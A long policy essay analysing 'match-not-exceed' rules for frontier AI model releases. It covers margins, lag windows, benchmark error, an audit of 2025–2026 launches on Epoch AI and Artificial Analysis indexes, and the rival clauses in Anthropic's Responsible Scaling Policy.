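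The 90-day figure is invented, and the clause would still need the earlier provisions on copying and on groups of users. Testing would also cost more than it did for OpenAI, because the evaluator would have to retrain open-weight rivals too. A cheaper version could retrain only the developer's model, as OpenAI did, but it would sometimes block a release that a fairer test would allow.

| | gpt-oss release | AI Diffusion Rule | Foreign availability |
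|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Three Chinese open-weight models in biology; o3 in biology and hacking | The most capable published model from any developer | A comparable non-US item that buyers can actually get |
| Evidence | Tests of a version retrained for misuse, some run with an outside group | Combined benchmark scores, converted into training operations | Samples, sales records, independent comparisons and site visits |
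| Decision-maker | OpenAI | The exporter, using official guidance, or BIS on request | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a presidential override |
| Review date | None | None fixed; the threshold moves when someone publishes a stronger model | None fixed; BIS may reopen a finding, and an override lasts six months unless extended |
| Most useful part | Testing what attackers could make of the model | A ceiling that moves without a new rule | Keeping the restriction until someone proves real availability |

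## Setting the margin and the waiting time

Even when an evaluator can compare two models, the drafter of the rule must still choose two numbers. The margin, m, is how far a new model may exceed the best rival model, and the lag window, L, is how long a developer must wait before matching a rival's release. A careless choice of either can make the rule ineffective.

### How a small margin adds up

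When two companies take turns releasing models, each can use the other's last release to go m points higher. After n such releases the public frontier has risen by

n × m.

With m = 2 and six releases a year, the rule allows a rise of 12 points.

Epoch AI's index normally rises about 14 points a year, so this margin would permit nearly all the progress that would have happened anyway. If the frontier normally rises g points a year and developers make n releases a year, a margin of m points slows them only when m is smaller than g/n, which here is about 2.3 points. Releases can also come faster than six a year. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. Two companies keeping up that pace would make nearly ten releases a year, and the margin would have to be below about 1.5 points to slow them.

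The margin should apply only to rivals' scores. If it also applied to a developer's own past releases, that developer could raise its score from 100 to 102, 104 and 106 by itself.

Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, they test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly worse treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so treatments gradually become less effective. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin on the older drug's original placebo trials as well as the latest comparison. Drug regulators already ask for narrow margins, but *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials,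 concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent a loss of effect on average.

For AI models, the equivalent of the placebo trial is a dated baseline. No release in a given period may exceed the public frontier as it stood on a fixed date, such as 1 January, by more than m. The drafter could instead set the margin to zero, or keep the margin and cap the total advance for the year.

| Rule | Most the frontier can rise in a year | Main difficulty |
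|---|---|---|
| 2-point margin, six releases | 12 points | It hardly slows anyone |
| Zero margin | 0 points | Measurement error blocks about half of all equal models |
| 2-point margin over a baseline reset each January | 2 points | A company outside the rule may pass the baseline in March |
| 2-point margin with a shared cap of 4 points a year | 4 points | The first two releases can use up the whole allowance |

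The dated baseline is probably the best of these options. Its problem is easily fixed by raising the baseline as soon as a developer that has not adopted the rule releases a stronger model. A shared cap is harder to fix because it rewards whoever releases first. Separate caps would avoid that, but two companies allowed 4 points each could together raise the frontier by 8.

### What measurement error does to a margin

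A model's score depends partly on luck, and the standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the difference between two models, A and B, that evaluators test separately:

SE of the difference = √(SE of A² + SE of B²).

If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1. A 2-point margin would then wrongly block about 17% of new models that are exactly as capable as their rivals, because they would score more than 2 points higher by chance. A model that is really 4 points ahead would also have a 17% chance of appearing to be within the margin. The assumed error of 1.5 points is not too high, given that Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

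Widening the margin to 3.5 points would cut false alarms to 5%, but six releases a year could then raise the frontier by 21 points, so better testing is a safer way to reduce them.

Repeating the test helps up to a point. Miller separates the luck in a model's answers from the luck in which questions the test happens to contain, and asking the same questions again averages out only the first. In his example, where answers are right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, K answers to each question multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by

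(1 + 2/K) / 3.

Using four answers per question halves the variance, which would cut the false alarm rate from 17% to 9%. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at about 5%.

The evaluator can measure the difference more precisely by giving both models the same questions and comparing their scores question by question. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.1 to 1.5 without adding any questions. Adding questions also helps. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, and by the same formula a 2-point difference needs about 2,180. (He appears to have miscalculated one input, and correcting it would reduce both numbers by a quarter.) Related questions add less information than independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage,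 the true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

Developers can also abuse repeated testing. If a developer could have both models retested as often as it liked and submit only the most favorable result, a model that is really 4 points ahead would have a 61% chance of passing within five attempts. The evaluator should therefore average every result.

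Testing many skills separately causes the reverse problem. The clause on proof required the rival to equal the new model in each listed skill. With five skills, a 2-point margin in each and independent errors, an equally capable model would fail at least one comparison 61% of the time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, applies standard corrections that demand stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. These corrections would protect the honest developer but would also let through more models that really are ahead in one skill. It seems better to list only the few skills that matter most and test each one heavily.

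Luck also inflates the ceiling when the rule counts several rivals. If three rivals are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 1.3 points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by retesting the apparent best rival on new questions and using only the second score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to compare all the models together while accounting for related questions.

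Repeating a test does not reduce other errors. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an Anthropic engineering post, reports a 6-point difference on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and least computing resources. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of 0 to 8 points when the same model used tools through different software, although only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Developers may also run different questions. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI tested o3 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to distrust gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. A 2-point margin is therefore meaningless if each company reports its own score.

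### What a waiting time costs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model should complete half the time. If this horizon doubles every D months, then a follower that must match the frontier of L months ago has a horizon shorter by a factor of

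2^(L/D).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (about 4.2 months), with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. The pace may since have increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The last row of the table shows the effect of halving the doubling time.

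| Doubling time, D | Factor for L = 3 months | Factor for L = 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 129 days | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 104 days | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 65 days | 2.6 | 7.0 |

If the leader's model has a 12-hour horizon, as Cotra reports for Opus 4.6, a three-month lag would limit a follower to about 7.3 hours and a six-month lag to about 4.5 hours.

These hours are much less certain than the factors. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was using.

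A given factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks models complete inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies, and that the length of OpenAI's tasks grew more slowly than the trend between June and October. If D were 12 months for ordinary work, a three-month lag would put the follower behind by a factor of only 1.2.

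Customers will notice the lag mainly as a number of missed releases. If a leader launches every 2.5 months, the interval between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a three-month lag spans 1.2 release intervals and a six-month lag spans 2.4. A follower with a three-month lag would be one release behind for two months of each cycle and two behind for the other half month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only seven weeks after GPT-5.4. At that pace, the same lags span 1.9 and 3.7 intervals, though real launches are less regular than this.

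A lag also limits creep. Because a rival must wait L months after each release before building on it, the frontier can rise by at most m points every L months. With a 2-point margin, the limit is 8 points a year for a three-month lag and 4 for a six-month lag.

But the margin uses up part of the lag. At 14 points a year, 2 points are worth about 1.7 months of progress, more than half of a three-month wait. They are worth less time if progress is faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives a trend of 29 points a year, read from METR's graph of Anthropic's models, and at that pace 2 points would be worth about 25 days.

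The right waiting time, L, depends on why the developer is waiting. If the purpose is to give outsiders time to test the rival's model first, L should be set in weeks or months, regardless of the doubling time, D. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement and skips some releases altogether, so a shorter lag would achieve little. If the purpose is to keep the follower a fixed distance behind, L should change with D. For example, staying at half the leader's time horizon means waiting exactly one doubling time, currently about 4.2 months. A fixed number of months seems safer, because a lag tied to D gets shorter as progress speeds up, which is when testers most need the time.

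With invented numbers, a clause might read:

"Every quarter, an independent evaluator will publish a ceiling for each group of users. The ceiling is the score of the best rival model the group could obtain three months earlier, plus one point. The evaluator will test the models on the same questions and equipment and average all the results. We may always release models that score no higher than our earlier ones."

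Developers who all followed this clause could raise the frontier by at most 4 points a year.

### When a finished model is too strong

Developers commission models months before they know when rivals will launch or how good the rivals' models will be. Suppose a follower plans to launch T months from now, the public frontier is F, and rivals improve by g points a year. If T is longer than L, it should aim for a score of about

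F + g × (T − L)/12 + m.

With F = 100, T = 6, L = 3, g = 14 and no margin, the target is 103.5. If rivals improve at half the expected speed, the ceiling on launch day is only 101.75, and the developer must hold its model for another three months. If they improve twice as fast as expected, the ceiling is 107, and the developer has built a weaker model than it could have sold.

A longer lag makes planning easier, because the ceiling on any date depends only on models that rivals released at least L months earlier. With a three-month lag, the developer in the example has to guess three months of rivals' progress instead of six.

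Developers can partly forecast how strong their own models will be. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But that forecast leaves out the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecast from loss alone would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

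Rivals are harder to predict. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A competitor that used the old trend to set its target in late 2025 would probably have aimed too low.

A fixed limit would remove the guesswork about rivals, because companies would know it before they started training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss. He proposes "common limits" that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies would first have to agree on a scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's,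 which makes their perplexity per piece look lower. Pachocki's proposal also limits development itself, so it is closer to pacing than to matching.

Under a matching rule, companies will probably aim high, since they can hold back a model that is too strong but cannot quickly improve one that is too weak. They will then often have to decide what to do with a finished model that exceeds the ceiling.

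The surest way to comply is to hold a model that exceeds the ceiling until the ceiling rises to meet it. At the normal pace, a developer would hold a model 4 points above the ceiling for about three and a half months. During that time it loses sales, as Anthropic did with the Mythos-class models, and has to protect valuable weights from theft. It also gains time for testing and can use the model in-house, unless it has accepted one of the separate waiting periods proposed for using new models in AI research.

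Restricting the model brings in some money sooner. The developer can offer it to vetted users, if the rule sets a higher ceiling for them, or block the skills in which it is too strong, as Anthropic did for hacking with Fable 5. Blocking skills works only as well as the safeguards. A developer that sells access through an interface could also limit how long the model reasons, which can lower scores a great deal, as it did for gpt-oss-120b. Customers might recover some of the lost ability by running the model many times, so the evaluator should test for that.

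Releasing a smaller model means paying for more training and testing, though the smaller model is cheaper to run. It also may not be weaker at every task. For example, gpt-oss-20b slightly outscored gpt-oss-120b in mathematics. An earlier version of the large model would be quicker to prepare, but it may not be weak enough. dprkay identified two pairs of Anthropic models that seemed to be earlier and later versions of the same model, and the models in each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. An earlier version may also have had less of the later training that teaches a model to be honest and harmless. A developer that expects to need a weaker model should therefore train one alongside the large one.

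## Applying the rule when developers leapfrog

Leapfrogging developers take turns releasing the most capable model, so the limit under a match-not-exceed rule keeps changing. Five American companies launched flagship models so often between November 2025 and November 2026 that the best rival model could change within days. None of the five had promised to follow the rule in that period, so the verdicts below are only a test of how it would have worked.

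### The launches from November 2025 to August 2026

An auditor should start by choosing one outside index and saving a dated copy. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suits a long sequence of releases. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, switched to it in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only recent models for the newest version of its own index. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

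The auditor next removes any model that scored no higher than one its developer already sold, since the rule lets developers count their own past releases. This removes GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, among others. For each remaining launch, the auditor finds the best rival model on general sale the day before and subtracts its score from the new model's. Here, a launch counts as matching if the two scores are within 1 point of each other.

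| Launch | Model and score | Best rival the day before | Difference | Verdict | Days until a stronger model appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | +2.8 | Exceeding | 23 |
| 24 Nov | Anthropic, Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | −3.1 | Behind | – |
| 11 Dec | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | +2.0 | Exceeding | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, 156.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | +3.2 | Exceeding | 28 |
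| 5 Feb | Anthropic, Opus 4.6, 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.1 | Matching | – |
| 17 Feb | xAI, Grok 4.20, 152.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | −4.1 | Behind | – |
| 19 Feb | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | −1.6 | Behind | – |
| 5 Mar | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | Opus 4.6 | +3.6 | Exceeding | 49 |
| 8 Apr | Meta, Muse Spark, 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −6.0 | Behind | – |
| 16 Apr | Anthropic, Opus 4.7, 155.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −2.6 | Behind | – |
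| 23 Apr | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Opus 4.7 | +5.8 | Exceeding | 47 |
| 28 May | Anthropic, Opus 4.8, 157.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | −4.0 | Behind | – |
| 9 Jun | Anthropic, Fable 5, 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | +0.8 | Matching | Still first on 13 Aug |
| 8 Jul | xAI, Grok 4.5, 153.9 | Fable 5 | −8.6 | Behind | – |
| 9 Jul | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1, 154.3 | Fable 5 | −8.2 | Behind | – |
| 5 Aug | Meta, Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 | Fable 5 | −7.3 | Behind | – |
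| 12 Aug | xAI, Grok 4.6, 156.2 | Fable 5 | −6.3 | Behind | – |
| 13 Aug | Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 | Fable 5 | −5.4 | Behind | – |

(The differences use unrounded scores, and a dash means that a stronger model was already on sale or appeared the same day.)

Five of the 18 launches exceeded the best rival model, four of them by OpenAI and one by Google. Anthropic matched it twice and was otherwise behind, while xAI and Meta never came within 4 points of it. Including Chinese developers would again leave these results unchanged.

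Among the five apparent breaches, GPT-5.5 Pro is the only model whose 90% range from Epoch AI lies wholly above the best rival's range. An auditor could call that launch a breach with some confidence, but should describe the other four as probable breaches.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. But the new top model does not always come from a different company. On the September scores, OpenAI held first place from 11 December to 9 June by repeatedly replacing its own best model.

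### Which verdicts depend on the wording

Half of the 18 verdicts change under at least one of three reasonable alternatives. The first widens the margin from 1 point to 3. The second compares only standard models and leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions, as a drafter might do if few customers treat them as substitutes. The third keeps the 1-point margin but adds a three-month lag window.

| Launch | Original verdict | 3-point margin | Standard versions only | Three-month lag |
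|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Exceeding | Matching | Exceeding | Exceeding |
| Opus 4.5 | Behind | Behind | Behind | Matching |
| GPT-5.2 | Exceeding | Matching | Matching | Exceeding |
| Opus 4.6 | Matching | Matching | Exceeding | Exceeding |
| Grok 4.20 | Behind | Behind | Behind | Exceeding |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Behind | Matching | Behind | Exceeding |
| Opus 4.7 | Behind | Matching | Matching | Matching |
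| Opus 4.8 | Behind | Behind | Matching | Exceeding |
| Fable 5 | Matching | Matching | Exceeding | Exceeding |
| Total breaches among all 18 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

All five of Anthropic's launches are on this list. A defender of the company could use the original test, under which it never broke the rule. A critic could leave out the Pro versions and find two breaches, or add the lag and find three. OpenAI's launches of February, March and April 2026 broke the rule under every version of the test.

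Whether Pro versions count matters most for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model on launch day and named GPT-5.5 as the closest. Epoch AI also scored GPT-5.5 Pro, which Fable 5 led by less than a point. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 on the same index was 3.8 points. The two indexes use different scales, but most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of rival.

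If the rule had counted limited releases such as Claude Mythos Preview, it might have permitted GPT-5.5 Pro. But Epoch AI's September data include no overall score for Claude Mythos Preview, so the index cannot show whether the two models matched.

### The autumn launches

Artificial Analysis gives the clearest comparison of the launches after August. It changed its tests twice that autumn, so the September scores come from one version of its index and the October and November scores from another.

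| Launch | Model and score | Best rival then available | Difference | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic, Fable 5.1, 53 | No more than 48 | At least +5 | GPT-6 Astra tied it two days later |
| 3 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Fable 5.1, 53 | 0 | Opus 5.5 passed it by 27 October |
| By 27 October | Anthropic, Opus 5.5, 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | +1 | Fable 5.2 passed it by 9 November |
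| By 27 October | Google, Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | At least 57 | At least −7 | – |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Fable 5.2, 65 | No more than 60 | At least +5 | Still first on 17 November |
| 17 November | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | Fable 5.2, 65 | About −3 | – |

The September scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 of its index, which also gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48. The October scores come from its announcement of version 5, most of which is based on private questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives the release date of Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives its score.

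GPT-6 Astra shows how much a change of tests can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Yet OpenAI's launch figures, reprinted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, put it fourth on the version of Artificial Analysis's index then in use, at 61.2 against 65.7 for Fable 5.1. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting a tie, having updated its coding test and added one on automating office work. OpenAI had featured both new tests at the launch. An auditor would therefore have found the model 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 or level with it, depending on which version of the index they used.

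In November the overall ranking was clearer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, and trailed only Fable 5.2. On the overall score, OpenAI was following, and Anthropic had broken the rule eight days earlier.

GPT-6.2 Astra still led in several areas, including scientific research tasks and robotics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put it 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. A rule that allowed a model only to match rivals in each listed skill would have blocked the launch if the list included scientific research. A company can therefore trail overall while leading in the areas its customers care about most, and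 it will naturally advertise that lead.

### Two launches on the same day

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. The order affects how each model compares with its rivals, but Epoch AI records only the day of each launch. If OpenAI launched first, Opus 4.6 was 1.2 points behind the best rival model. If Anthropic launched first, Opus 4.6 matched the best rival model, GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI could count Opus 4.6 as a rival's release, which would reduce the amount by which GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded its best rival from 3.2 points to 1.2.

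Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's. Each may have anticipated the other's release from rumours or its usual pace, and either could have moved its launch by hours or days. Neither could have had an independent comparison before launch, because outside testing takes time. Three days later, Provenance Brief's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 led every model tested by then, while OpenAI's new model "looms". Epoch AI needs results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a model.

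An earlier pair of same-day releases is harder to judge. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic first offered Claude publicly. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2, and the oldest Claude model it scores, Claude 2 from July 2023, at 119.5, so the original Claude was almost certainly behind GPT-4. But the best OpenAI model on sale the day before was a version of GPT-3.5, and Epoch AI scores a June 2023 version of that model at only 113.0.

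If the original Claude fell between the two OpenAI models, it was better than the best public model on 13 March but worse than the best one on 14 March. This matters to the dispute over what Anthropic promised. People who remember the first Claude as a weaker follower of GPT-4 are comparing it with a model that Anthropic could not have used to justify its decision, unless someone at OpenAI or one of its partners had revealed how good GPT-4 was.

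### Three ways to handle ties

One way to handle ties is to judge each company by what was public when it decided to launch. This seems the fairest option because it doesn't hold a company responsible for what a rival kept secret. Under this rule, Opus 4.6 matched the models on sale before the two February launches, and GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded them.

Outsiders rarely know when a company decided to release a model. The company may choose the week in January, confirm the day in February, and release the model an hour after its rival releases one. Since the ceiling set by rivals' models tends to rise, the company gains by claiming that it decided on the latest of these dates.

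Another tie rule treats launches within a set number of days as simultaneous, so that neither can justify the other. It has the same effect as a short lag window, and a rule with a three-month lag therefore needs no separate provision for ties. Anyone with a calendar can apply it, although the number of days matters:

| Later launch | Gap since the rival's launch | If the rival's launch counts | If the two are simultaneous |
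|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, after Gemini 3 Pro | 6 days | Behind | Matching GPT-5 Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra, after Fable 5.1 | 2 days | Matching | 2 points above Opus 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, after Fable 5.2 | 8 days | Behind | 2 or 3 points above the next best rival |

GPT-6.2 Astra could rely on Fable 5.2 under a seven-day window but not under an eight-day one. The clause must also specify which date starts the count, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to everyone else over the following days. Of the 18 launches in the first table, 13 came within a week of a rival's, so the drafter should expect the provision for ties to apply often.

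The remaining option is to test both models again afterwards, with the same questions and settings. This gives a better estimate of which was stronger, but the answer may keep changing. Epoch AI fits all its scores together, so new models and benchmarks can shift the scores of old ones. Opus 4.6 was 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro in its data from around July 2026, but 0.1 points below by September.

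Fable 5 fell behind and then moved ahead again. ProPakistani reported in June that Epoch AI scored it at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. It was 0.3 points behind in the July data and 0.8 points ahead in September. The standard version of GPT-5.4 moved further, from half a point below the best rival in the scores used earlier to compare reference sets to 1.5 points above in the September scores.

A 1-point margin is enough to cover the score changes for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and the five breaches in the first table would also be breaches on the July scores. With no margin, a company could break the rule in June, comply in July and break it again in September without releasing anything.

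The calendar rule is probably the best of the three for deciding whether a company may launch a model, because the company and its critics can both work out the answer in advance. Retesting serves the narrower purpose of keeping a mistakenly strong release from permanently raising the developer's limit, which depends partly on its own past releases. If a retest finds an excess larger than the margin, that excess should not count toward the developer's future limit.

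### How everyone can answer while the frontier rises

The public frontier rose 12.2 points, from 150.3 to 162.5, between the launches of Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5. Launches were so frequent that the company behind each advance could point to a recent one by a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 Pro a week after Opus 4.7. Forty-seven days after GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic released Fable 5.

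A developer that says "we answered a rival" tells readers the order of the releases, and perhaps its motive, but not how strong its new model is. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 a week later. OpenAI could truthfully have called GPT-5.5 Pro an answer to Opus 4.7, even though its previous model was already ahead of Opus 4.7.

Leapfrogging between companies accounts for less than half of the rise. GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro together added 6.6 points, and each replaced an OpenAI model that no rival had passed on the September scores. OpenAI may still have been responding to rivals that were catching up. Launch dates alone cannot show whether one launch made another happen sooner.

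An outsider would need to know what a company planned before a rival's release to tell whether the company is responding to the rival or leading, because it could issue the same press release in either case. A company that finishes a 160-point model in March and holds it until a rival reaches 160 in May is following the rule. Another company might finish the same model in March, schedule its launch for April, and then describe the launch as a response to a rival's 155-point model.

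A clause on records might read:

"We will give the evaluator a sealed, dated record when we set a model's target score, when we finish the model, when we first set a launch date, and on the day before launch. Each record will include the model's latest scores and our forecast of the best rival model. In the last two, we will also name the rival release we rely on and explain any change to the date, the price or the model's settings. The evaluator will publish the records 90 days after launch."

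The outsider would first check whether the named rival model was already on sale when the company set its launch date, and then whether the company changed anything after the rival model appeared. A target well above the company's own forecast of rivals would be evidence that it meant to lead. Moving the launch a week earlier without changing the model would show that the company changed only its timing in response.

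Companies could write these records to influence later readers, so the evaluator should add scores from its own tests. This is feasible, since Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before release and Epoch AI's July data list pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. An evaluator with access to two companies' unreleased models must compare each only with models already on sale. Approving a launch because of a rival model due the next day would reveal the rival's plans.

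Secrecy could also make the records useless after the launch. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, to estimate how fast the company was progressing. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Before the first record is sealed, the company and the evaluator should therefore agree on what the evaluator will publish, and limit it to dates, scores and the name of the rival model, which reveal little about how developers train their models.

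## Tying safeguards to what rivals do

A match-not-exceed rule limits only capability, so a developer that has matched a rival's model could also match the rival's weak safeguards. Several AI companies' safety policies already contain a rival clause, which changes the company's duties according to what competitors do. Anthropic's is the most detailed, and events came close to triggering it in November 2026.

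### How Anthropic's clause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy allowed an exception based on other developers' actions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

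By version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company might lower its own requirements if an ordinary competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

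Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had helped develop the idea of such policies, gave a personal account of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

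That is accurate, but the rewrite also changed the default. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to delay unless a careless rival gave it a reason not to. Version 3 requires a delay only if rivals are either far behind or demonstrably careful, so when Anthropic knows little about them, the default is now to go ahead rather than wait.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections on models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. These include filters that block dangerous answers and checks on users exempted from them. For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to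 stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights. It says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Those recommendations also depend on other developers. Anthropic thinks a company's security should be strong enough to stop the most capable attacker not bound by a credible safety regime. A reckless rival is therefore a reason for stronger security, whereas under version 2.1 it could have been a reason for weaker safeguards. Both responses can make sense. A rival's dangerous product reduces the harm added by another such product, but a rival that might steal the weights increases the harm from leaving them unprotected, so a drafter should treat the two cases separately.

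### The three scenarios in Appendix A

A one-page table at the end of the policy lists the competitor commitments. Two of the table's three scenarios use the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", the company has such a model, or will imminently develop one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

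In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then meet or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture", and must again delay if it can't. This resembles the usual matching rule, but it sets a minimum on safeguards instead of a maximum on capability. Anthropic does not specify whether it must match the best of these competitors or only the weakest.

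Suppose a strong safety case needs a score of at least 80, and two rivals score 95 and 85. Anthropic might then have to reach 95 or 85, depending on how the duty is read. If the weaker rival slips to 79, Anthropic no longer has to reach either score, because the scenario requires all competitors to be careful. A small lapse at one company would remove the duty completely instead of lowering it a little.

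| Situation, once Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained or its lead has gone |
| Competitors are close, and all can make a strong safety case | Match or beat their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make that case | No required delay |
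| Anthropic cannot tell | Use its best judgement |

The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", applies to models of any strength. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to equal it, but need not delay anything. OpenAI's new monitoring is a possible example. It has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If equally useful monitoring of Claude had an overhead of 30%, the duty might not apply.

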